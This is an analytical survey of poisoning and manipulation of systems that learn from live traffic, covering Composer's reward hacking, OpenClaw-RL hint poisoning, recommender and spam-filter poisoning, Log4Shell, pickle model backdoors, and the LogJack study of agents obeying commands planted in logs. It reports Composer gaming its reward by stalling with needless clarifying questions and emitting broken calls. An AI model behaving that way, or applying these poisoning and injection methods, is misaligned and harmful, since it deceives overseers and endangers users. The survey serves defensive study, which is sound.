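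Cursor doesn't publish its reward values, but an invented example shows the incentive. If a success earns +1 and a failure −1, an honest attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6. A broken call is discarded and has no effect on the parameters, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 and therefore better than an honest attempt. Training can make broken calls more likely without ever rewarding them. It makes the honest attempts less likely, and since the probabilities must add up to one, everything else becomes more likely, including the broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

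The other case involved edits, which Cursor uses to calculate part of the reward. Composer wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. This was harder to recognise as a fault because such questions are often useful. But a quirk in the reward function meant that Composer benefited from asking more questions no matter how many it had already asked, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

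Both faults came from ordinary decisions about which records to keep and how to score them. An attacker who knew of such a rule could also exploit it. For example, a user with an altered client might corrupt the format of every session in which a behaviour they wanted to promote went badly, so that those sessions would be discarded and only the successes would remain in the training data.

### Whether real users expose the tricks

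Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking, their term for this behaviour, is a bigger risk when training on real use but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will complain if it isn't, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report that Cursor can use to improve its system. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that raises it must be better.

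The argument is reasonable for the faults it was written about, since a programmer whose agent keeps asking questions will eventually lose patience. But even here, according to the account, monitoring, not user complaints, caught the drop in edits.

A reward based on user behavior fails against users who want the model to go wrong. Such a user keeps the insecure code in a project created for the purpose, thanks the agent and never files a bug report. The reward still captures what this user wants, so it favors insecure code. Honest users may not help either, because they can only object to what they notice. They may keep insecure code that runs well, just as customers in the earlier example kept using the malicious library.

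The large number of honest users is Composer's main protection against hostile ones. Cursor says its reward signal is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress, and a few accounts have little influence in a large batch. As with the backdoors described earlier, this protection is weak where honest users provide no data to counteract the attacker's. It would also weaken if Cursor tailored versions of Composer to particular organisations or types of work, which the company is exploring. In a version trained on 200 people's sessions, each person would have 0.5% of the influence.

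The five-hour cycle lets Cursor correct a fault the same day, but it also lets an attacker see within hours whether an attempt has worked and adjust the next one.

### Replies and tool outputs in OpenClaw-RL

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further in *OpenClaw-RL* and train an agent on whatever happens after each of its actions, which they call the next-state signal. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, this signal may be the user's reply or a tool's output. The user's device sends the interaction to a server, where a second model, the judge, extracts two things from it.

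One training signal is a judge's score of +1, −1 or 0 for the agent's action. If the judge votes several times, the majority vote counts. A repeated question from the user suggests that the action failed, and a passing test suggests that it succeeded.

The judge also checks whether the reply contains a useful correction. If so, it condenses the correction into a short hint, which in the library example might be "the library closes at five". The software adds the hint to the original prompt, measures the probability the model now gives each word, and trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. A hint shows which words to change, whereas a score only shows whether the answer was good. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses a similar method without a separate hint. Training on real conversations from WildChat improved that paper's models on standard tests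 without making them worse at other things, so ordinary noise in users' replies doesn't necessarily ruin the training.

Each kind of signal has its own possible authors:

| What the agent works with | Signal | Who could write to it |
|---|---|---|
| A personal device | User's replies, tool results | The user, and anyone whose web page, file or message the agent reads |
| A command line | Printed output, exit code | The author of any program the agent runs |
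| A graphical interface | Changes on the screen | The owner of the website or app on display |
| A code repository | Test results, code changes, style warnings | Anyone who can edit the code or its tests, including the agent |
| An outside service | Returned values, error messages | Whoever runs the service |

Most of these people have no account with the model's operator, so limits on accounts wouldn't stop them. Some evidence suggests that a hostile service can have a lasting effect on a model's behavior. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), the attacker runs a server that the model consults as a tool during training. When training reinforced the server's responses, the model acquired biases that persisted on inputs where it didn't contact the server. The attacker couldn't directly change the training data, the reward or the parameters during this stage.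 But the attack assumes that somebody had already poisoned the model and that the training environment allowed internet connections.

Wang and colleagues tested personal assistants on three users simulated by a language model. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted the sessions before the assistant met each user's preference unprompted three times in a row. This took an average of 10.3 sessions when the three users shared a model and 15.0 when each had their own.

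Nobody has tested the system with a hostile user, but its design gives such a user many opportunities to influence the model. It takes a training step after every 16 samples, so a single busy user could supply an entire batch, and if several people share the model, the update affects all of them. The method limits how strongly a hint can act on any one word, but a user can repeat the same correction on later days. The judge in this experiment was also the same small model as the assistant, so it would be unlikely to notice a false correction about something the assistant didn't know. Wang and colleagues say in their conclusion that misleading corrections or malicious instructions may poison the model, and that real deployment needs stronger filtering of the training data.

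Their results suggest a safer alternative for some products. Mem0, a system that stores notes about each user without changing the model's parameters, needed 15.1 sessions when each user had a separate assistant, almost the same number as training. An operator can also delete a bad note. However, the notes take up space in the model's input every time it answers, and training was clearly faster when users shared a model.

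### When false rewards can succeed

The number of false rewards an attacker needs depends partly on the task. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove an exact condition for a class of problems called linear Markov decision processes. In these problems, an agent makes a series of decisions, and both the rewards and the chances of moving from one situation to the next are weighted sums of fixed features.

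The attacker sees each reward and may replace it before the agent learns from it. The cost of the attack is the total size of the changes. The attacker wants the agent to follow a target policy π†, a rule that names an action π†(s) for each situation s. The paper calls a problem attackable if the attacker can achieve this in nearly every episode at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This is possible exactly when ε* > 0, where

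ε* = max over false rewards of { min over s and a ≠ π†(s) of [Q(s, π†(s)) − Q(s, a)] }

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect, under the false rewards, after taking action a in situation s. The minimum covers every situation that the target policy reaches. The false rewards must stay within a fixed size and must leave the rewards for the target actions unchanged. So ε* is the largest margin by which the attacker can make the target action look better than every alternative. (It has nothing to do with ε, the poisoned share of a batch.)

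If the margin is positive, the attacker can falsify rewards less often over time, because it only has to do so when the agent departs from the target, and an agent that learns well departs from it less and less. If the margin is zero or negative, the attacker has to keep falsifying rewards without this decline, even against a standard learning algorithm with no special defences.

Attackers cannot reach some targets with false rewards. Suppose the reward for an answer is a straight-line function of its length. False rewards can tilt the line either way, making the longest or the shortest answer look best, but they cannot make a medium-length answer look better than both, because a straight line has no peak in the middle.

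The researchers tested the condition on three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run backwards. They first had to approximate each task as a linear problem. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 97% to 100% of the cases where the condition predicted that an attack would work, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of the cases where it predicted failure.

Nobody has proved anything similar for large language models. The theorem's attacker is also much stronger than a typical user, because it can alter every reward the agent receives. That fits an insider or someone who controls part of the pipeline, whereas a user can only falsify rewards from their own sessions. For a task that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, the negative result is therefore more useful than the positive one, because if this attacker can't succeed with limited changes to the rewards, neither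 can a user.

### Fake clicks and recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows, have learned from clicks for much longer than language models have. Researchers have even attacked live ones. Yang, Gong and Cai, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, presented in 2017, studied lists of the "people who viewed this also viewed" type. A website can build such a list by counting how often people view two items in the same session. According to the paper, YouTube measured the similarity of items i and j as

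s_ij = w_ij / (w_i · w_j)

where w_ij is the number of co-visits and w_i and w_j are the numbers of views. Dividing by the views prevents popular videos from filling every list, but it also makes fake visits to unpopular videos more effective. Two videos with 1,000 views each and 10 co-visits have a similarity of 0.00001. Now take a video with only 100 views that nobody has viewed together with either of them. If an attacker adds 10 fake co-visits between it and one of the two, their similarity is about 0.00009, nine times as high. YouTube left out videos below a minimum number of views, which limited the problem somewhat.

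For three weeks, the researchers used one computer to automatically open pairs of pages on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site they picked 20 items to promote and 20 to push off other items' lists. On YouTube they made about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours. By the end, each promoted video appeared on average in the lists of more than 200 other videos, which together had over 600,000 views. More than half of their attempts to get a video onto a particular list succeeded.

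The attack worked less well on eBay, partly because eBay doesn't show how many views an item has, so the researchers had to guess. In simulations, showing view counts only in ranges of 2,000 reduced the attack's effect by about 40%. None of the five websites used CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that distinguish people from scripts.

This is unusually strong evidence, because the systems were real and the researchers had no inside access. But it describes those websites as they were almost a decade ago, and a table of co-visit counts is a very simple model. Modern recommenders learn parameters from a large grid of users and items, in which each user, real or fake, is a row. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) describes the usual form, in which 1 means that a user clicked on or bought an item and 0 means that nobody knows whether they would like it.

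Attacks on these systems have had more mixed results. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) extended the attacks to neural networks. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) found that such attacks can lose much of their effect if the attacker prepares them on a different kind of model from the website's. The attacks also worked less well for unpopular items, which presumably need promotion most. The fake users tended to resemble one another in the model's internal representation, so a defender who identified a few could look for the rest nearby.

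In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to manipulate a website's recommendations by controlling 0.05% of its users, rather than the 1% that researchers had long assumed was the minimum. On a website with a million users, that would be 500 accounts. The fake users click on both the item the attacker wants to promote and another item that is easier to recommend, so that the system learns to associate the two. On Amazon book data, an attack with 0.1% fake users put the promoted book in the top 20 recommendations of 1.14% of the targeted users, up from none. With 0.05% fake users, the figure was 0.38%.

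These effects are real but small. The percentages are consistent with 12 and 4 people in a group of 1,050. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings with about 6,000 users, 0.05% was one fake user, who raised the figure for one recommender from 5.82% to 6.20%. Two runs of the same recommender without any attack gave 5.36% and 5.82%, a bigger difference than the attack made. Mao and colleagues used stored datasets and didn't test whether a real website would have detected the accounts.

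An attacker may not need fake accounts if some real users are AI agents. In *The Like Trap* (2026), the attacker writes a series of posts for a simulated social network. The early posts match a person's interests, so an agent browsing on that person's behalf likes them. The recommender then shows the agent later posts in the series, which match those interests less and less. The researchers ran an OpenClaw agent for 50 users over 400 rounds each, and the planted posts grew to fill a large part of the feed. Every like came from a genuine account, so checking who sent the likes would not have exposed the attack.

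### Tay and the chatbots that followed

Microsoft's Tay, probably the best-known chatbot that users have corrupted, is weaker evidence of data poisoning than its reputation suggests. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours it was repeating racist and political statements and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. It had posted more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

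Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on March 25. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, he blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability during Tay's first 24 hours. He said Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this one. A spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills".

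Microsoft didn't specify in either statement what the vulnerability was or whether Tay's parameters changed. Tay would repeat a sentence if a user asked it to, which explains some of the worst tweets without any learning. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that the chatbot would get smarter and offer a more personalised experience the more people chatted with it. Microsoft therefore meant it to learn something, but a chatbot can personalise its replies by storing notes or phrases. The offensive tweets that Tay seemed to compose itself could have come from parameter updates, from stored conversations, or from a model that was already capable of writing them when provoked. Comparing Tay's parameters before and after the launch would show whether they changed, but Microsoft's statements don't include such a comparison.

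Meta's BlenderBot 3, released in 2022, provides better evidence of what people send to a chatbot meant to learn from them. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), crowdworkers judged 31% of a sample of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. That is about 13% of the sample, though a rude message isn't necessarily an attempt to poison the chatbot.

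*BlenderBot 3* (2022) compares two ways of learning from users' messages. One judges each message separately, and the other also considers what else the same user has sent, so a person who is often abusive has less influence even when a particular message looks fine. The second method worked best on the researchers' benchmark and also did better in early tests on real conversations. Those tests covered only 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the trolls in them made little effort to hide. An attacker could build up a good record with ordinary conversations before sending harmful ones.

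## Security filters that learn from the traffic they inspect

Attackers send much of the traffic that a security filter learns from, so it lacks the advantage of a chatbot's or shop's logs, where honest records usually far outnumber false ones. In one public collection of 92,189 emails for testing spam filters, 57% are spam.

Spammers and intruders change their methods, so a filter trained only once, even on carefully checked data, would soon be out of date. If the operator instead keeps retraining it on recent traffic, every attack the filter inspects may become a training example. An attacker can add a record just by sending traffic through the filter, without an account or an altered client.

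*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) discusses intrusion detectors, which monitor a network for signs of a break-in. Some store past examples and reuse them at every update, so one corrupted example can affect all later versions. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor can fade as a model trains on clean data, but a detector that keeps replaying the poisoned examples may never lose it.

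### Blocking legitimate use or letting attacks in

Cinà and colleagues call it an availability violation when poisoning stops a system from working for legitimate users. They call it an integrity violation when malicious activity gets past a system that otherwise works normally. (This is a narrower use of "integrity" than Banerjee and Aarne's, which covers any secret modification.)

An attacker might want a filter to block legitimate use for at least two reasons. A company bidding for a contract might want its rivals' bids to land in the customer's spam folder. A spammer might want the filter to block so much real email that its users turn it off. Users are likely to notice blocking on that scale. They are less likely to notice if the filter instead starts admitting one more type of attack, because their legitimate use isn't disrupted.

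Attackers can make the filters that protect AI models block harmless requests or admit harmful ones. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning about 1% of the training data of a safety classifier retrained on logged attacks could cause either failure.

### Spam filters

SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, learns by counting words. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how an attacker could turn this counting against its users. SpamBayes starts by giving each word w the score

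P(w) = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam in the training set that contains the word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 is evidence of spam, and a score near 0 is evidence of legitimate email. SpamBayes adjusts the scores of rare words slightly, then combines the scores farthest from 0.5 into a score for the whole message, ignoring words that score between 0.4 and 0.6. By default, it classifies a message as legitimate if the message scores 0.15 or less, as spam if it scores above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

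The attacker sends spam that contains large numbers of ordinary words. Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the attacker adds 101 messages containing all three of these words:

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very common word | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A supplier's name | 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
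| A project's code name | 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The common word's spam score hardly changes, because so many legitimate messages contain it. The supplier's name used to be evidence that a message was not spam, but SpamBayes now ignores it. The code name has become strong evidence of spam, although the attacker is the only spammer who has used it.

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the victim always correctly labels the attack messages as spam, so careful labelling doesn't help. In their experiment, the attack messages contained 90,000 words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. When these messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email.

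The attacker's share of the data was larger than that 1% because the attack messages were so long. Nelson and colleagues point out that when attack messages of this type made up 2% of all messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original set. An operator who looked at message length would have spotted them, though the attacker could use a shorter word list.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, in which the attacker tries to block one future message, such as a rival's bid, by guessing some of its words. With 300 attack messages added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the target messages. The test used only 20 targets, so the 60% figure is rough.

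The researchers' best defence tested each message before training on it. It trained a small filter with and without the message and compared the two on 50 other messages. Adding a message stuffed with dictionary words made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while adding ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 more such errors. A cut-off between these values caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones. But the defence couldn't recognise focused attacks, because the message they target hasn't arrived yet and so isn't among the 50.

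Another attempted defense recalculated the filter's thresholds from the training data. No legitimate email was then classified as spam, but almost all the real spam was classified as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox, so a user would have had to sort it by hand.

### Network anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags traffic that differs. An attacker can hide an attack by first changing what the detector classifies as normal.

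Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tried this on traffic data from Abilene, a research network with 12 main sites (*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, 2008). The detector measured traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes. It used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. Four patterns described normal traffic, and the detector raised an alarm when too much of the current traffic didn't fit them.

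The simulated attacker controlled one site and planned to flood a particular route with traffic. For a week beforehand, the attacker added irregular extra traffic to that route. PCA captures the largest variation in the data, so the extra traffic shifted the detector's model of normal traffic towards the route, and the flood then fitted the model better.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. It missed about 8% when the attacker had increased traffic along the route by 4%, and 24% after a 10% increase. A slower version of the attack raised the volume by 5% each week and gave the attacker a 50% chance of going unnoticed after three weeks. An operator who compares each week only with the previous one may not find a 5% rise suspicious.

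Using more patterns didn't protect the detector. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposes a defence that replaces PCA with a method less sensitive to extreme values. This method resisted the poisoning better than PCA and raised fewer false alarms when poisoned.

Another kind of detector keeps a running average of normal traffic and flags whatever lies too far from it. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives mathematical limits on how well an attacker can poison such a detector. An unconstrained attacker can poison it effectively, but constraints, such as a cap on the attacker's share of traffic, can make the attack arbitrarily difficult. This is encouraging for an operator who can restrict each sender's share of the training data, but less so on a network where most of the unusual traffic comes from attackers.

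Recent attacks that use a trigger need much less poisoned data. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted working backdoors in neural networks that classify network connections. They poisoned as little as 0.001% of the training data, which is 10 records in a million, and the detectors still performed almost normally on clean traffic.

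### Attempts on Gmail and VirusTotal

All these attacks took place in experiments. The best account of attempts on a deployed filter is *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018). Bursztein, who then led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

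Bursztein had access to Google's own data, so this is good evidence that the attempts took place, but it doesn't show that they worked. He doesn't say how many reports the spammers sent, how many accounts they used, or whether the filter let more spam through afterwards. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that scores senders' reputations, so a false "not spam" report could affect one part without changing the final decision.

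Bursztein recommends that operators limit how many training examples each user can contribute, or give less weight to each further report from the same user. He also warns that attackers may report a competitor's legitimate content as abusive, so he advises against penalising content directly in response to user reports.

The evidence is weaker for a case involving VirusTotal, a website where anyone can have a file scanned by more than 70 antivirus engines. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware (malware that locks files and demands payment). Someone had submitted many variants in a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was 74% to 98% similar. McAfee's researchers concluded that someone had used a program to generate the variants from one original.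 Many of the variants wouldn't run, but several antivirus vendors began classifying them as that ransomware.

The catalogue also states that the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to identify the ransomware, but it names no affected model and gives no before-and-after measurements. The vendors' verdicts don't prove poisoning, since an unaltered detector might have flagged files so similar to real ransomware. The entry gives no date more specific than 2020, lists the attacker as unknown and cites no references. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another public database of AI failures, repeats the description and credits the same McAfee team, so it isn't independent confirmation.

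There is better evidence that such an attack could work. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) added recognisable traces of malware to harmless Android apps. The apps still behaved harmlessly, but an average of 20 antivirus engines flagged each one. Researchers and security companies often label a file as malware if enough engines flag it, so these apps could enter their training sets with the wrong label.

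In a test with 40,000 apps, poisoning 1% of the training set reduced the performance of malware detectors by 15% at settings that allow few false alarms. Poisoning 0.015%, or 6 apps, could make a detector flag one particular harmless app while the detector's overall performance held up. A company could use this to damage a rival's product. The result applies to anyone who trains a detector on VirusTotal's verdicts without checking them. Lan and colleagues don't assume that antivirus companies retrain their main engines on files from VirusTotal.

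### Learning firewall rules from live traffic

A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website, usually by looking for signs of known attacks. *WAPP* (2026) presents a system that instead learns from live traffic what legitimate input looks like and blocks everything else. The system writes explicit rules, such as which characters a field may contain, so the traffic determines these rules rather than the weights of a neural network.

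Rules learned from traffic can stop attacks that ordinary firewalls miss. In one test, 5 of 11 disguised attacks got past a standard set of attack signatures. Learned rules for two simple fields, a search term and a page number, blocked all five.

The researchers tested how much poisoning these rules could tolerate by training on everything the firewall had let through, with WAPP's own protections turned off. For the username field of a practice website, they used 990 legitimate records and tested the resulting rule with ten attacks. With no poisoning, the rule blocked all ten. With 0.2% poisoned traffic, it admitted 17% of them on average over three runs, which the paper classes as "degraded". It admitted half at 0.5%, which the paper classes as "broken", and all ten at 1%.

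With 990 legitimate records, 0.2% is about two malicious requests and 0.5% is about five. So few are probably enough because, without its protections, the system allows special characters that hardly any users type. If so, the number of malicious requests matters more than their share, so a busier website would be no safer.

Even without poisoning, the rule for a free-text comment field let through 30% of the attacks. Real comments contain much of the same punctuation as attacks, so a rule based on characters can't separate the two well.

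WAPP's protections consist of seven signals that help it decide what to learn. The researchers tested them on a separate dataset with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned records. They measured resilience to poisoning as

resilience = 1 − 2ac / (a + c)

where a is the share of test attacks that the learned rules admit, and c is the share of rules that admit at least one attack. With no signals, resilience was 53%. The table gives the figure for each signal used alone.

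| Signal | What WAPP requires | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Attack flags | The existing firewall didn't flag the request; three flags ban the sender | 73% |
| Response status | The website answered the request successfully | 73% |
| Source diversity | At least 50 network addresses before WAPP writes a rule | 57% |
| Volume | At least 50 requests before WAPP writes a rule | 57% |
| Spread over time | Requests spread over at least 12 hours | 57% |
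| Limit per address | At most 30 requests from one address (off by default) | 53% |
| Character frequency | A special character appears in at least 90% of a field's values | 74% |

With all seven signals, resilience rose to 90%, compared with 62% for a 2003 method that builds a statistical profile of each field. Resilience here is not the share of attacks blocked. The rules admitted about 35% of the test attacks with no signals, 29% with the 2003 method and 9% with all seven.

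Character frequency contributed most. Removing it from the full set of signals lowered resilience to 77%, while removing any other single signal did not lower it. Attack flags and response status helped mainly against poison that the existing firewall had flagged or the website had rejected. They would do little in the username test, because every malicious request there had passed the firewall and received a successful response.

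The signals that require many addresses and a long period are easier to satisfy. The researchers simulated an attacker who sent requests from 60 addresses for more than 12 hours. The attack still failed, because no more than half of the field's values ever contained the character the attacker wanted WAPP to allow.

The experiments ran on three applications in a controlled setting, with simulated attackers and no production traffic. The 90% figure comes from only one of the applications. Cyshield, the security company that supported the research, employs most of the paper's authors. It is unknown how well the signals would work on a busy commercial website or against an attacker who had studied them.

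### The cost of strict rules

The character-frequency signal also blocks many legitimate users. With WAPP's default protections, the rules for the username and comment fields admitted none of the test attacks, even when 10% of the traffic was poisoned. But they blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment in the test, far above the paper's 5% limit for false alarms. On another set of comments, the comment rule rejected "Great product, arrived on time!" because too few other comments contained commas or exclamation marks.

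Having a language model write the rules from the same filtered traffic reduced this problem but didn't solve it. The model's rule for comments blocked 26% of legitimate comments, compared with 78% for WAPP's usual method, but it let through two of the ten attacks.

Lowering the character-frequency requirement for usernames from 90% to 10% improved the results. In a new test, the rule then accepted all 43 legitimate usernames and still blocked all 13 attacks.

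Lowering the requirement also makes poisoning easier. Suppose n legitimate values lack a certain character and an attacker sends k requests containing it. The character reaches a required frequency f when

k / (n + k) ≥ f, or k ≥ n · f / (1 − f)

With 990 legitimate values, an attacker needs 8,910 requests to supply 90% of all values, but only 110 to supply 10%. On a new page with 50 legitimate values, the attacker needs 450 and 6 requests, respectively. *WAPP* reports poisoning tests for requirements between 70% and 95%, but not for the 10% setting that made the username field usable.

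## Logged text that is executed or obeyed

A security filter changes because a training job learns from the traffic the filter logged. In the code route, a program treats the logged text as an instruction rather than as training data.

This can change a model's parameters only if four conditions all hold:

1. The attacker's text gets into a log.
2. A program carries out the text, or part of it, when it should only store or display it.
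3. That program holds credentials, or runs on a machine where it can find some.
4. Those credentials allow changes to model files, training data or the settings of a training job.

If any of these conditions fails, an attacker can't change the parameters by this route, but could still do so through false training records. Operators can do little to keep an attacker's text out of a log, because applications have to log what outsiders send them. They have much more control over what the log readers do with the text and which credentials those readers hold.

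### Log4Shell

For eight years, attackers could make a server run their code just by getting it to log certain text. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, was in Log4j, the Java logging library whose later newline-escaping problem is described above. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, a volunteer proposed a feature in July 2013 that let Log4j look up data through a standard Java directory interface, and the maintainers accepted it.

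Log4j also performed these lookups when a log message contained a request for one, even if a stranger had written that part of the message. The stranger could direct the lookup to their own server, which could send back code for the application to run. Escaping line breaks, which prevents log forging, wouldn't have stopped this attack because the request fitted within a single, correctly formatted entry.

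An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on November 24, 2021, and the maintainers released a fix on December 10. The flaw received the highest possible severity score, 10.0, because an attack was simple and required neither an account nor any action by the victim. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit it. CISA's *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities* (2021), a joint advisory with agencies from four other countries, warns that an attacker could take full control of a vulnerable system.

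Companies struggled to find every copy of Log4j because developers had built it into thousands of other software packages. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, although nobody had authoritative figures.

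Log4Shell is proof that logging a string can run code, but the effect on a model would depend on which machine ran the code. A web server that can only send log records would let the attacker do little more than send false ones. A machine that prepares training data would be much more useful to the attacker. The string could also pass harmlessly through the web server and run code on the first machine later in the pipeline that logged it with a vulnerable copy of Log4j.

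### Files that run code when a program loads them

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a scanner for such files, distinguishes data-based formats from code-based ones. The most common code-based format is Python's pickle. When a program loads a pickle model, a small interpreter builds the model's objects by running the instructions in the file, including any that an attacker has added.

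Data-based formats such as SafeTensors avoid this problem, but developers have been slow to switch. *PickleBall* (2025) found that pickle models were still common on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, and that their monthly downloads were rising. Developers who convert a model to SafeTensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) examined five model-hosting platforms and found about 45,000 repositories that run arbitrary code when someone loads a model. This is a count of repositories that expose users to the risk, not a count of attacks.

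A line of logged text doesn't become a pickle file by itself. The danger arises when an attacker can also choose where a file is saved, as some senders could with the Fluent Bit flaw described earlier, and a training job later loads that file. It also arises when a pipeline stores intermediate data as pickle files in a folder that too many programs can write to.

*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) lists flaws that let outsiders run code in two platforms used for training models, Ray, which spreads computing jobs over many machines, and MLflow, which tracks training runs and stores models. These flaws are old, so they are weak evidence about current versions. Careless configuration is probably a more lasting problem. Many companies train models on Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of computers. *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow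 MLOps* (2026) reviews studies of common weaknesses in Kubernetes, including unchanged default settings, badly configured access roles and insecure storage of passwords and keys. Any of these could give a program that reads logs unintended access.

### What access was enough to alter a model

Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* provides the best evidence on the last condition. Hawkins works for IBM X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to attack their systems, and describes attacks the team has carried out.

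On Amazon's SageMaker platform, the team needed permission to read and write files in the storage service that held the models, but only read permission in SageMaker itself. They didn't need permission to run training jobs or edit the model registry. On Microsoft's Azure ML, an access token stolen from one data scientist was enough. In both cases, the team downloaded a pickle model, added code to the file and uploaded it to the original location. When the client's system deployed the model, the code ran and gave the team control of the machine.

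These attacks added code to the model file rather than retraining the weights. But anyone who can replace the file can also swap in one with different weights. An operator who restricts the model registry but leaves the storage beneath it open has therefore protected very little.

The team also showed how one credential leads to another. In one attack, they found the password for an MLflow server in plain text in a data scientist's notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. In another, they used a stolen token to change a project file in a code repository, and the training system fetched and ran the file. Hawkins notes that training machines often hold credentials for other systems, including the company's main data stores.

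All these attacks began with stolen credentials rather than a log. An attacker who ran code through a log would gain similar access only if the affected machine held similar credentials. Hawkins also provides searches that flag any account that looks up, downloads and then replaces a model within 24 hours. An engineer making a normal update could also trigger an alert, so someone has to check each one.

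### Agents that follow instructions in logs

An AI agent that reads logs and runs commands can obey text that an attacker has put in those logs, because a language model receives its instructions and the text it is analysing in the same form. Unlike Log4Shell, this does not require a flaw in a logging library.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested this with agents that debug cloud software. Of the 42 log entries or reports in the test, 32 contained a planted command and 10 were harmless. They covered five kinds of cloud log, including error reports, software build output and records of account activity. Some of the planted commands would have given an attacker more permissions, copied private data, or downloaded and run a program. Shah tried each entry five times with each of eight models, for 160 attack trials per model, and repeated the whole test with different standing instructions. The test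 software intercepted every command, so none ran.

In the table, "planted command" means that the model's first dangerous command exactly matched the attacker's. "Any dangerous command" also includes commands the model came up with itself.

| Model | Planted command, allowed to fix problems | Any dangerous command, allowed to fix problems | Planted command, told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|
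| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The attack explains only part of Llama's result, because Llama also issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with the harmless entries. Some of those entries described repairs that engineers had already completed, so a model that carries out any command it reads in a log is dangerous even without an attacker.

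Recognising an attack didn't always stop a model from acting. Claude Sonnet noticed the planted command in 115 of 160 trials and never copied it, but still issued 31 dangerous commands of its own. In one case, Gemini removed a suspicious web address from the planted command and then issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a production system.

Filters that screen the input missed almost all of the attacks. Microsoft's detector flagged one of the 32, Google's flagged none, and an open-source detector flagged one attack and one harmless entry. Amazon's detector didn't inspect the results of an agent's tools. The detectors caught the same commands when Shah removed the surrounding log text. Timestamps, service names and references to repair manuals apparently made the commands look like routine operations.

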